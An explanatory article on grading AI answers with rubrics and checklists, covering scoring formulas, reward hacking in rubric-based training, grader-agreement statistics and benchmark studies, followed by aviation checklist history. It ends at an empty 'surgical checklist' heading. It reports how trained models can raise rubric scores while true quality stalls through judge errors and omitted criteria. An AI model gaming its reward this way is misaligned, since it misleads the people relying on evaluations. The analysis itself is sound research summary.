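# Rating AI outputs with checklists and rubrics, and what the lists miss

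## What is rubric or checklist rating?

Rubric rating grades a piece of work by checking it against a written list of requirements and combining the results into one score. Teachers have long marked essays this way. Since about 2022, AI developers have used rubrics on language models' answers, both to measure the models and to train them. They need rubrics for questions that have no single right answer. A computer can check a sum or run a program to see whether it works, but a person or another model has to judge a reply to a worried parent.

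*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces. Each criterion, or item, is one requirement that the grader marks as met or not met, and each usually carries a weight. A checklist is the plainer form, a list of yes-or-no items. Graders use checklists to measure work that someone else has finished, whereas pilots and surgical teams use them as prompts during their own work.

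### Impressions, comparisons and lists

The quickest way to grade an answer is to read it and give it a single number, which is called a holistic rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this as a baseline, with a language model rating each answer from 1 to 10. A holistic grader can take anything into account, including a dangerous remark that nobody foresaw. But the score doesn't include the grader's reasons, and two graders can give the same score for quite different ones.

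In a comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which avoids the question of what a 6 means. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first widely used chatbots, typically collects tens of thousands of these choices and trains a model to predict them. The choices don't come with reasons either, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues pointed out in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that nobody can feasibly summarize the combined effect of so many.

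A grader using a checklist or rubric answers a series of small questions, and anyone can read the verdicts afterwards to see where an answer lost points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used physician-written criteria to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results for health questions. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, so their main weakness was leaving out material that physicians expected to find.

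Some methods don't fit neatly into one category. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole list and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which is a holistic rating guided by a list. *DR Tulu* (2025), which deals with models that search for sources and write long answers from them, allows half credit on a criterion.

Some lists apply to every prompt and others to just one. A list that applies to every prompt has to be general. The one that Gunjal and colleagues tried had items such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information", and to check the second, the grader has to work out what the correct information is. A prompt-specific list can state that information. For example, HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, has the item "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", which takes hardly any medical knowledge to check. However, somebody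 has to write a new list for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the two kinds as one object at different stages. It calls the set of criteria that applies before any prompt arrives a constitution, and the version that suits a particular prompt a rubric.

The grader can be a person or a language model, which is called a judge or, in some papers, a verifier. Experts are scarcer and slower than models. Agnoli and colleagues had 41,180 pairs of answer and criterion to grade, and their coders had no clinical training, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after confirming on 3,000 examples that it agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another.

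### From verdicts to a score

The usual score is a weighted share. In words, the formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use is this:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of penalties avoided) ÷ total weight

A criterion can be positive, describing something the answer should do, or a penalty, describing something it should not do. Penalties have negative weights, but the sum uses only their absolute values. The resulting score is between 0 and 1.

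One prompt in HealthBench is "My baby has a fever." According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other fields, two physician-written criteria apply to it, each worth 5 points. To meet the first, an answer must convey enough urgency without alarm and include a referral to emergency care that the parent will not miss among other text. To meet the second, it must either ask for the missing facts or give advice for each likely case. The longer list below shows the arithmetic better. Its items and weights are made up, but its medical facts come from the NHS, Britain's public health service.

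| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to call for urgent medical advice if the baby is under 3 months old and has a temperature of 38°C or higher | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Asks the baby's age and temperature | +6 | No | 0 |
| Warns against sponging the baby down | +3 | No | 0 |
| Warns against too many clothes or blankets | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin (penalty) | −8 | No | 8 |
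| Total | 30 | | 21 |

The answer scores 21 out of 30, or 0.70. If it had recommended aspirin, which the NHS rules out for children under 16, it would have scored 13 out of 30, or 0.43. An empty reply scores 0.27 because it earns the points for not recommending aspirin.

HealthBench uses a slightly different formula, which subtracts an answer's penalties from the points it earns and divides by the total of the positive weights alone. The answer in the table therefore gets 13 out of 22, or 0.59, the version with aspirin gets 0.23, and the empty reply gets 0. Gunjal and colleagues instead word their penalties as good behavior ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. Both formulas rank the answers to a given prompt in the same order, but the scores differ, so 0.6 in one study may not be equivalent to 0.6 in another. Both also let points from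 minor items make up for points lost on a major one, which matters a good deal in training.

### From a score to training

Reinforcement learning uses such a score as a reward to train the model. The model produces answers, and training makes those that earned a high reward more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule for producing answers.

The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. An optimization procedure then adjusts the policy so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. Suppose four answers to the fever prompt score 0.90, 0.70, 0.43 and 0.27. The average is 0.575, so the procedure makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. This process repeats for other prompts.

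Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. The experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 8 answers for each of 64 prompts at every step, for 300 steps. The medical rubrics in that study typically have about 30 criteria, which means about 15,000 verdicts per step and more than four million per run. No panel of physicians could make that many verdicts, so the training depends on automated judges.

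Gunjal and colleagues show that rewarding a model for the right answer to a mathematics problem is a special case of rubric rating, in which the only criterion is that the final answer matches the known one. With longer rubrics, a high score is a less reliable sign of success. For example, a model can satisfy five rubric items about fever and still give a poor answer.

The rubric score is a proxy score, a measured number that stands in for the quality people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while the intended quality stalls or falls. It requires no intent to cheat, because optimization strengthens whatever scored well. Mahmoud and colleagues identify two sources of reward hacking. In a judge error, the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. In an omission, the list leaves out something that matters, though the judge may be right about every item on it.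 A better judge makes fewer judge errors but cannot repair an omission as long as it sticks to the list.

### From rules to rubrics

In 2022, two projects used written lists to train chatbots, though neither list looked much like today's rubrics. One project was DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue model that had to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. A human rater saw one rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies. The team trained Sparrow on both kinds of judgment, and the resulting model broke the chosen rule in 8% of these attempts. The researchers wrote that they "did not aim for completeness in our rule set", but a rater choosing the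 best reply could still mark down a fault that none of the 23 rules mentioned.

A few months later, Anthropic's project used a constitution, a list of about ten principles for making a model harmless. A language model was given two answers and one of the principles, and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. A second model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the policy with reinforcement learning. The principles therefore guided a comparison between answers, with no adding up of scores for separate items. People labelled answers for helpfulness but not for harm. Bai and colleagues conceded that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

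Anthropic changed how it writes its constitution in January 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026). The new document is meant to teach its model Claude the reasons for acting in certain ways. Anthropic explained that specific rules can work badly in situations their writers did not anticipate, or when a model follows them too rigidly. It kept a few absolute prohibitions for the highest stakes, where it wanted predictable, testable behavior.

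Lists for grading model answers became longer and more specific. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench (2025), covering 5,000 medical conversations. Weights run from −10 to 10. The item about antibiotics earns 7 points, while "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" loses 8 (warfarin is a blood thinner). Some criteria express a consensus among physicians and recur across conversations, while the others apply to only one. In the large subset that Agnoli and colleagues used, the median question had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid. A later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports its scores adjusted for length, since longer or shorter answers can sway automated grading.

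Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers began having models write the lists. Gunjal and colleagues did this in 2025 for about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. For each prompt, a strong model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items and labeled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then used these lists as the reward in training. Many variants followed in 2025 and 2026. *EvoRS* (2026) traces the development from broad principles to lists for a single prompt, and then to lists that change during training, but notes that the methods for turning verdicts into a reward have generally stayed the same.

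A list, however long, helps a grader only with what is on it. A grader who must say whether the fever reply recommends aspirin will notice aspirin. But if the reply also recommends ibuprofen without an age limit, the score stays at 0.70, because no item in the table mentions ibuprofen. The NHS advises against giving it to babies under 3 months. Where a physician had anticipated a particular inaccurate or harmful claim, Agnoli and colleagues found it in 22.2% of Google's summaries, but that figure cannot include harmful claims that no physician thought to write down. How much unlisted errors matter is an open question, both for graders using the list and for models trained to raise the score.

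## Do rubrics make graders agree, and does agreement mean accuracy?

If five judges all give the fever reply from the earlier table 0.70, their grading is reliable, meaning that different graders reach the same result. But if the reply also includes the unlisted ibuprofen advice, all five scores are too high. Validity is how well a score tracks what people want to know, in this case whether the advice is good for the baby. A score can't be very valid if it depends on who did the grading, but agreement among graders doesn't guarantee that it is valid.

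Researchers measure reliability by comparing graders with one another. Measuring validity requires comparing the grades with an outside standard, usually the verdicts of human experts.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It can be misleading when nearly every answer deserves the same verdict, because two judges who marked everything as met without reading it would agree 100% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common statistic, corrects for this:

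alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agree no more than they would by chance. In this made-up example, two judges check ten replies about fever against two criteria.

| Criterion | Both say yes | Both say no | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age and temperature | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
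| Avoids recommending aspirin | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |

The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the 20 on a criterion will differ. The first criterion has 10 yeses and 10 noes, so that probability is 10/19, or 0.53. The judges disagreed on 0.20 of the replies, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or 0.62. The aspirin criterion has 18 yeses and 2 noes, which lowers the probability to 0.19 and puts alpha just below zero. The judges agreed equally often on both criteria, but they never both flagged the same reply for recommending aspirin, so their verdicts are no evidence that they can spot it.

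Alpha also works for more than two graders and for scores on a scale, where 1 versus 5 counts as a larger disagreement than 4 versus 5. Cohen's kappa is a similar statistic for two graders.

Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 568 points from human peer reviews were correct. The pairs agreed on 84.7% of the points, but kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply that about nine in ten verdicts were "correct", so the scientists would have agreed on most points by chance. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, is lowered less by lopsided verdicts and is 0.81 for the same data. A claim of "high agreement" therefore means little without the name of the statistic and the balance of verdicts.

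In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models grade long research reports from three AI systems against 931 weighted criteria. The models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, roughly twice the rate for criteria about listing things or going into depth. Both models ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant under only one model's grades.

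### People grading with a list

Few controlled studies appear to have timed people rating the same AI answers with and without a list. The closest substitute is InFoBench, a dataset in which three experts graded 250 answers in two ways, once with an overall score from 1 to 5 and once with yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings from the two methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau was about 0.53 to 0.55, so the same experts ranked the same answers noticeably differently depending on whether they used a list. The comparison doesn't show which ranking was better, and since the experts did both tasks, one set of scores may have influenced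 the other.

Other studies report agreement among people who all had a rubric. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), Korean speakers trained for half an hour, then scored answers from 1 to 5 using a detailed rubric and a reference answer. Two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and their scores were more than two points apart in 17.1% of cases. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), experts who checked plans for analyzing health data agreed on 82.2% of individual rubric items. The tasks and graders also differed between the studies, so the items can't be credited with the whole difference in agreement.

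*DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, has the most encouraging figure for agreement. Reviewers using a rubric refined with a language model's help reached an alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for reviewers using the original criteria in an earlier study. However, the datasets differed in size, and the researchers caution against a direct comparison.

Annotators in *HREF* (2024) spent about three minutes on each comparison of two answers, with a checklist of aspects to consider. In a small pilot at the research organization RAND, non-expert graders with written criteria took about five hours to grade 47 student essays and about four hours to grade 48 biology answers, or roughly five to six minutes each. Neither project timed people without a list, so the figures don't show whether a list slows graders down.

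### Models grading with a list

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight models as judges with six kinds of model-written checklist. Each judge first graded every answer ten times without a checklist. The researchers then added a checklist only where the ten verdicts varied, on the theory that a judge needs help mainly when it is inconsistent. When judges picked the better of two answers, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist, and six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. When they scored single answers from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations.

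Furuhashi and colleagues also looked at checklist items that did not bring a judge's scores closer to the human scores. Many closely resembled items that people had written for the same tasks. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the human scores were themselves inconsistent, but an overall score may also depend on things that neither list contains.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, the RAND study (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), tested whether judges do better when the grading is broken into pieces. In its "single rubric" method, the judge reads the whole scoring guide and gives one score. For essays, the guide describes what each score from 1 to 6 looks like, so the result is close to a holistic rating with written guidance. The study split the grading in two ways. For technical answers, the judge checked each required element separately, and a program added up the results.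 For essays and for attempts to get harmful content out of models, a model broke the general guide into weighted subcriteria. The table shows the average distance from the experts' grades as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better.

| Task | How the work was split | GPT-4.1, single rubric | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-4.1 mini, single rubric | GPT-4.1 mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology answers | Required elements | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
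| Ordering DNA online | Required elements | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| Student essays | Subcriteria | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
| Harmful requests | Subcriteria | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.114 | 0.218 |

Splitting the rubric into subcriteria helped only the smaller model, and only on the biology answers, where a rubric could have as many as 22 elements. That set had only 48 answers, so the difference could be chance. The clearest result was on harmful requests, where the subcriteria more than doubled GPT-4.1's error. Dev and colleagues also report that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that figure compares stronger judges with weaker ones that used the same kind of rubric, so it isn't evidence against lists.

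Huynh and colleagues presented the same criteria in different ways to two older judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The judges usually agreed more with human graders when they received each criterion in a separate request instead of all in one. The effect was largest on InFoBench, where GPT-4o's tau with the human verdicts rose from 0.17 to 0.46. When the judge answered all the questions together, it leaned heavily toward "yes". On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with the graders rose further when the researchers added context and three graded examples. On word choice in one essay task, all the changes together raised tau from 0.44 to 0.55. But for Llama, adding the context and examples lowered agreement on three of the five criteria in that task, compared with separate requests alone.

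These results can differ from RAND's without contradicting them because the two teams measured different things. Huynh and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on each criterion with human verdicts, whereas Dev and colleagues compared final scores. A judge can get better at individual items without its total getting closer to an expert's overall grade if the items or their weights don't match what the expert had in mind. On InFoBench, by contrast, GPT-4o matched people's overall scores (0.54) better than it matched their yes-or-no answers even with separate requests. A list therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will grade better, and much depends on what is on it.

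### When the list is wrong

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the contents of the list directly. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a known human preference. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two drafts. A grader's accuracy is the share of pairs where it picks the answer people preferred, so guessing would score about 50%.

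For a random sample of 100 pairs, two people and a Gemini model graded the answers with human-written rubrics and again with rubrics that Gemini had written. With the human-written rubrics, people were right 92% of the time and the model 83%. With the Gemini-written ones, people fell to 61% and the model to 54%. Changing the rubric made a difference of about 30 points, while changing the grader made a difference of less than 10. Human judgment made up for little of the loss, even though the people could presumably see that some of the answers were poor. Nobody graded without a rubric, so the test doesn't show whether the human-written rubrics helped people or merely did no harm.

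Zhang and colleagues did include that condition for models. Across seven judges on the whole benchmark, accuracy was 39% to 57% with no rubric, 47% to 60% with a rubric that the judge wrote itself, and 73% to 85% with a human-written one. Even a poor rubric helped a little on average. The benchmark deliberately favors hard cases, such as pairs in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted, so judges go wrong less often on ordinary answers. Criteria written by people can also be expected to predict people's preferences. But every judge, including the strongest, was 22 to 28 points more accurate with the human-written rubric than with its own.

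Generated rubrics can miss that a request should be refused. In one pair of answers, the prompt asked for explicit, fetishistic writing about a real celebrity. The human-written rubric required a clear and respectful refusal. The generated rubric had items for the dialogue and physical detail the prompt called for, but none for whether to comply, and a judge using it chose the answer that complied over the refusal. Generated rubrics commonly put literal instruction-following above safety in the benchmark's safety cases. On those cases, one rubric-writing method with Gemini 3 Flash as judge was right only 25% of the time, compared with 91% with human-written rubrics and 50% expected from guessing.

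The same thing happened with a more mundane prompt, which asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The human-written rubric required the answer to say that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that used a made-up rate of 3%. Judges applying the generated rubric could agree perfectly and still prefer that answer.

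Zhang and colleagues compared the generated rubrics with the human ones item by item. Depending on the method, the generated rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of their own items matched nothing on the human list. Generating more rubrics for each prompt didn't help. With human-written items, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% accuracy when given only two and 85% when given eight. Two well-chosen items gave higher accuracy than a whole generated list, which suggests that most of the loss in accuracy came from missing criteria.

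Even with the best rubrics, the judges were wrong about 15% of the time. In some of these cases, the judge noticed that an answer failed a required item but preferred it anyway for its better explanation.

Models can learn to write better rubrics from people's preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected expert comparisons of two research reports for each of more than 5,000 questions. They trained a model to write rubrics under which the preferred report scored higher. On questions held back from training, the preferred report scored higher more often under these rubrics than under rubrics from models that had only received instructions. The experts had to judge thousands of reports but didn't have to write any criteria.

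### Agreement without accuracy

If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and clearer wording might make grading more consistent and more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea in October 2026 with five judges, three datasets and 129,770 grading requests. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation. The datasets were SummEval (news summaries with expert ratings), a sample from HealthBench (with physicians' verdicts) and USR (rated chatbot conversations).

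Han and Kim had a model, the editor, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into small clauses. For HealthBench, they kept the existing criteria. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the data, and Han and Kim ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed. The editor then used the judges' explanations to rewrite the most disputed clauses, adding examples of a pass and a fail where possible. It had no human ratings to work from. Finally, the judges graded the rest of the data with both the old and new rubrics.

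On SummEval, alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 after the editor rewrote the contested clauses. Huynh and colleagues had found that adding examples and context often raises agreement, so rewriting any clauses might have had the same effect. Han and Kim therefore included a random-clause control, in which the same editor followed the same instructions to rewrite the same number of clauses, drawn at random from those it had not selected as contested. With this version alpha was 0.572, about where it had started. Disagreement among the judges was therefore a correct guide to the clauses that caused it.

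Yet the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve. Their tau with the expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). The random-clause version had a slightly higher tau (0.516) than the contested-clause version (0.494), though that difference could be due to chance.

Suppose a clause reads "the summary contains only important information". Some judges fail a summary for one minor detail, and others pass it. The editor rewrites the clause to forbid all minor details, and the judges now agree. But if the human experts would have overlooked a detail or two, the judges agree on the wrong reading. Disagreement among judges shows that a clause is ambiguous, but not which meaning people intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses and a small set of human ratings to decide what they should mean.

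On the other two datasets, no change in alpha met the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance, which were a change of at least 0.05 and a confidence interval that excluded zero. Alpha rose by 0.027 on USR and fell by 0.012 on HealthBench. The HealthBench test was weak because the edits affected only 15% of the graded items. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the editor may have favored wording that those judges read in the same way. Han and Kim also recorded their plan in their own version-controlled files rather than with an outside registry. The study is still a fairly strong warning against treating agreement among judges as a sign of accuracy, since agreement rose on SummEval while accuracy did not change.

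Han and Kim also found a judge error that better reasoning alone would not have fixed. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer containing only questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. A second judge gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Such errors can become more frequent once a model is training against the judge.

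Developers can also raise agreement by removing the items that lower it. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* dropped 7 of its 33 rubric items to make its automated grader more reliable. The dropped items concerned fixed values in the analysis and how the data are distributed when summary statistics are calculated, which can matter a good deal in a health analysis. Removing them made the grading more consistent, but the score no longer covered those faults. Examiners who use checklists in clinical examinations face a similar choice.

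### Where physicians disagree

All these comparisons treat human verdicts as the standard, but experts disagree even about a single criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts in which 186 physicians judged an answer against one of 34 widely used criteria. Nearly every answer-criterion pair had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

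Disagreement among physicians limits how well any grader can score against them. When two physicians split, a judge must disagree with one of them, so even a judge that matched the physicians on every unanimous case would agree with individual verdicts only about 89% of the time. The physicians' agreement looks weaker after correcting for chance. They marked the criterion as met in 77% of verdicts, and at that rate chance alone would produce disagreement on about 35% of cases. Their alpha works out to a little under 0.4, close to the 0.375 that Han and Kim's five judges reached on their HealthBench sample before any rewriting.

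Differences between physicians, such as how strictly they graded, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on how an individual physician read a given answer against a given criterion. The criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting the criteria would probably not remove most of the disagreement. No medical specialty stood out for unusually high disagreement.

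Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that benchmark designers could address. When the user's message was ambiguous or left out relevant information, physicians split on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When the message was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Apparently, physicians can agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, but they fill in missing facts differently. Still, this distinction explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

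Some of the rest may be plain inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded a HealthBench case twice, so we can't tell how many of the splits are lasting differences of opinion rather than inconsistency.

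## What have aviation and surgery learned about checklists?

Researchers studying checklists in cockpits and operating rooms can count crashes, deaths and complications instead of relying on an expert's opinion of the work. Physicians can agree on whether a patient died within 30 days of an operation, even though they may disagree about whether a reply to a worried parent is good enough. Researchers have also sat behind pilots and watched them use their checklists, so we know a fair amount about how checklists fail.

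### The first pilots' checklists

On October 30, 1935, the US Army Air Corps tested Boeing's Model 299, a large four-engine bomber, at Wright Field in Ohio. The plane climbed to about 300 feet with its nose far too high, stalled and crashed. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, had never flown a Model 299 before. He died, and so did Boeing's test pilot, who was behind him to give advice.

The officers who investigated found nothing broken. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, they blamed a lock that held the elevator, the hinged part of the tail that raises or lowers the nose. They thought it improbable that any pilot would discover the problem in time, because the plane behaved almost normally on the ground and the force from the locked elevator became overwhelming only as the plane gained speed in the air. On earlier aircraft, crews had locked the controls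 with a piece of wood with a hard-to-miss red streamer. The Model 299 had an internal lock that the pilot released from the cockpit. In the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, Donald Putt, the co-pilot, who survived, recalls that neither he nor Hill had released it. The investigators also considered it possible that the handle was only partly pressed or that the mechanism was faulty.

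After the crash, Air Corps staff wrote checklists for each stage of a flight, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) recounts. The Model 299 became the B-17, and more than 12,000 were built. The idea of a checklist had been around for decades. In his 1918 "hints" for flying the Bristol Fighter, a British squadron commander told pilots to check that the oil pressure was right and the temperature was between 65 and 85 degrees. But air forces mostly expected pilots to memorize such instructions, and Britain's Royal Air Force still did in 1937.

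The elevator lock was an ideal checklist item because a pilot could easily forget it, could check it in seconds, and was unlikely to notice the mistake otherwise before it became fatal. Other hazards on the B-17 needed a different fix. Pilots easily confused the flap lever with the landing-gear lever, and Catchpole and Russ (2015) point out in *The problem with checklists* that designers had to change the levers. Stories that credit the checklist alone with making the plane safe tend to omit this redesign.

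### What a cockpit checklist is for

By the late 1980s, US regulations had long required airlines to give pilots checklists, but hardly anyone had studied how to design one. Degani and Wiener (1990) did so for NASA in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, after several crashes in which crews had misused their checklists. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, interviewed pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports.

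In their account, a checklist is mainly meant to ensure that the crew sets up the plane correctly on every flight, even when the pilots are tired or under stress. It also divides the work between the pilots and lets each check the other. Most airlines prefer a method called challenge and response. The pilots first set the switches and levers from memory, in a fixed sequence called a flow. One pilot then reads out each item on the list, both look at it, and the other says what state it is in. For "landing gear", the reply might be "down, three green", because a green light comes on for each part of the gear that has locked into place.

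This method gives the crew two chances to get each listed item right. Some airlines instead use a "do-list", where one pilot reads out an item and the other sets it on the spot. This is quicker, but the crew goes through the list only once, so if an interruption makes them skip an item, nothing later in the procedure brings them back to it.

Airlines disagreed about how long a list should be. A list that covers every setting can verify more fully that the plane is ready, but pilots may rush through a long list or skip it. Degani and Wiener found one airline whose checklists for the DC-9-50 had 81 items between engine start and takeoff. This plane flew short routes, on which a crew may go through its lists up to ten times a day, and the airline's pilots said they were worried about poor discipline. Pilots on long flights, who might use the lists once or twice a day, minded a long list less.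 Lengths varied widely even for the same plane. For the ground phase of a Boeing 757 flight, one airline had 50 items and another had 13, partly because the second relied on the plane's computers to warn about some settings.

Lists also grow because adding an item is an easy response to an incident. One airline's 757s twice landed while flight attendants were still standing in the aisle. Their signal to prepare the cabin was the "no smoking" sign, which came on automatically when the pilots lowered the landing gear. A government inspector required the pilots to switch the sign on by hand and added this step to the list they complete before landing, when they are already busy. Degani and Wiener warn that a checklist can become a "dumping site" for such problems. Each new item may solve the immediate problem, but pilots take the list less seriously as it gets longer.

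Their case for short lists rests on observation and interviews, not on an experiment comparing long and short lists. They also concede that an airline with a short list would find it hard to show that the list works, and even harder to defend it after an accident involving an item it had left off. Their guidelines recommend splitting a long list into smaller ones and putting the most critical items near the beginning, where an interruption is less likely to make the crew miss them. The guidelines don't set a maximum length.

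### Responding without looking

Many pilots told Degani and Wiener that going through a checklist could become a "sing-song", in which they gave the reply from memory without taking in the actual setting. Many also said they had looked at a control in the wrong position and called it correct, because it had always been in the correct position on earlier flights.

The crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 in Dallas in 1988 may be an example of a crew answering a checklist item without checking it. The crew took off without extending the flaps, which give a wing the extra lift it needs at low speed. The cockpit recording shows that they went through the checklist and gave the right answers. One officer called out "flaps", and another replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light" in less than a second, which left little time to look at the lever, the dial and the light.

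Two decades later, Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, tried to measure how often such things happen. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight. Checklist use accounted for 194 of them, and monitoring, which means keeping track of the plane and of what the other pilot is doing, accounted for 391. The other 314 were in operating the plane.

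Only 18% of the deviations were caught or even discussed by anyone.

Crews and others, such as air traffic controllers, corrected 35% of the errors in operating the plane, 14% of the checklist deviations and 6% of the monitoring deviations. Berman couldn't tell how often a pilot noticed a colleague's mistake but chose not to mention it. Rank probably plays a part, since captains caught 28% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12% of the captains'.

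Dismukes and Berman classify 43 of the checklist deviations as "responding without looking", meaning that a pilot answered without inspecting the item, answered before inspecting it, or called it correct when it wasn't. Their shorter account, *Designing a Better Error Trap* (2010), describes a captain who was looking down at his flight bag when the first officer asked about the doors. He answered "Closed" although a cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain looked straight at a switch and said "On" when it was off.

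They suggest several explanations, which they call somewhat speculative. A pilot who remembers setting a switch a few minutes ago may see no need to look again, but the memory may be from an earlier flight. A pilot who does look may see what they expect, especially in a brief glance. After hundreds of repetitions, hearing the challenge can also be enough to trigger the reply automatically.

In rare cases such a lapse contributes to a disaster. In August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios took off with its cabin pressure control on manual, probably because maintenance staff had left it there. The pilots missed the setting during their preflight procedures and again during two checklists. They misread the warnings that followed and lost consciousness as the plane climbed. It flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

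The figures from the 60 flights are less alarming than they look. Dismukes and Berman estimate that errors per opportunity were probably well under 1%. One airline's lists contained 197 challenges and responses, and crews averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight. That is 1.6% per entry, but a pilot can depart from the procedure in several ways on each entry, so the rate per opportunity is lower. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no discernible outcome beyond a slightly weaker safeguard, while about 9% put the plane in a state that the crew had to correct. The study is good evidence that experienced professionals sometimes answer without looking, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do, because Berman was the only observer and judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads.

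Some remedies are simple. Berman and Dismukes recommend pointing at each item while answering, as they saw one pilot do. Degani and Wiener advise airlines to have pilots reply with the actual value instead of "checked" or "set", because a pilot can say "set" without reading anything. They also cite estimates that nuclear power plant workers miss about 10 items in 1,000 on a list with no way to mark progress, compared with three in 1,000 on a list they can tick off. Ticking therefore seems to help people keep their place, though they can still tick an item without checking it.

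### The surgical checklist

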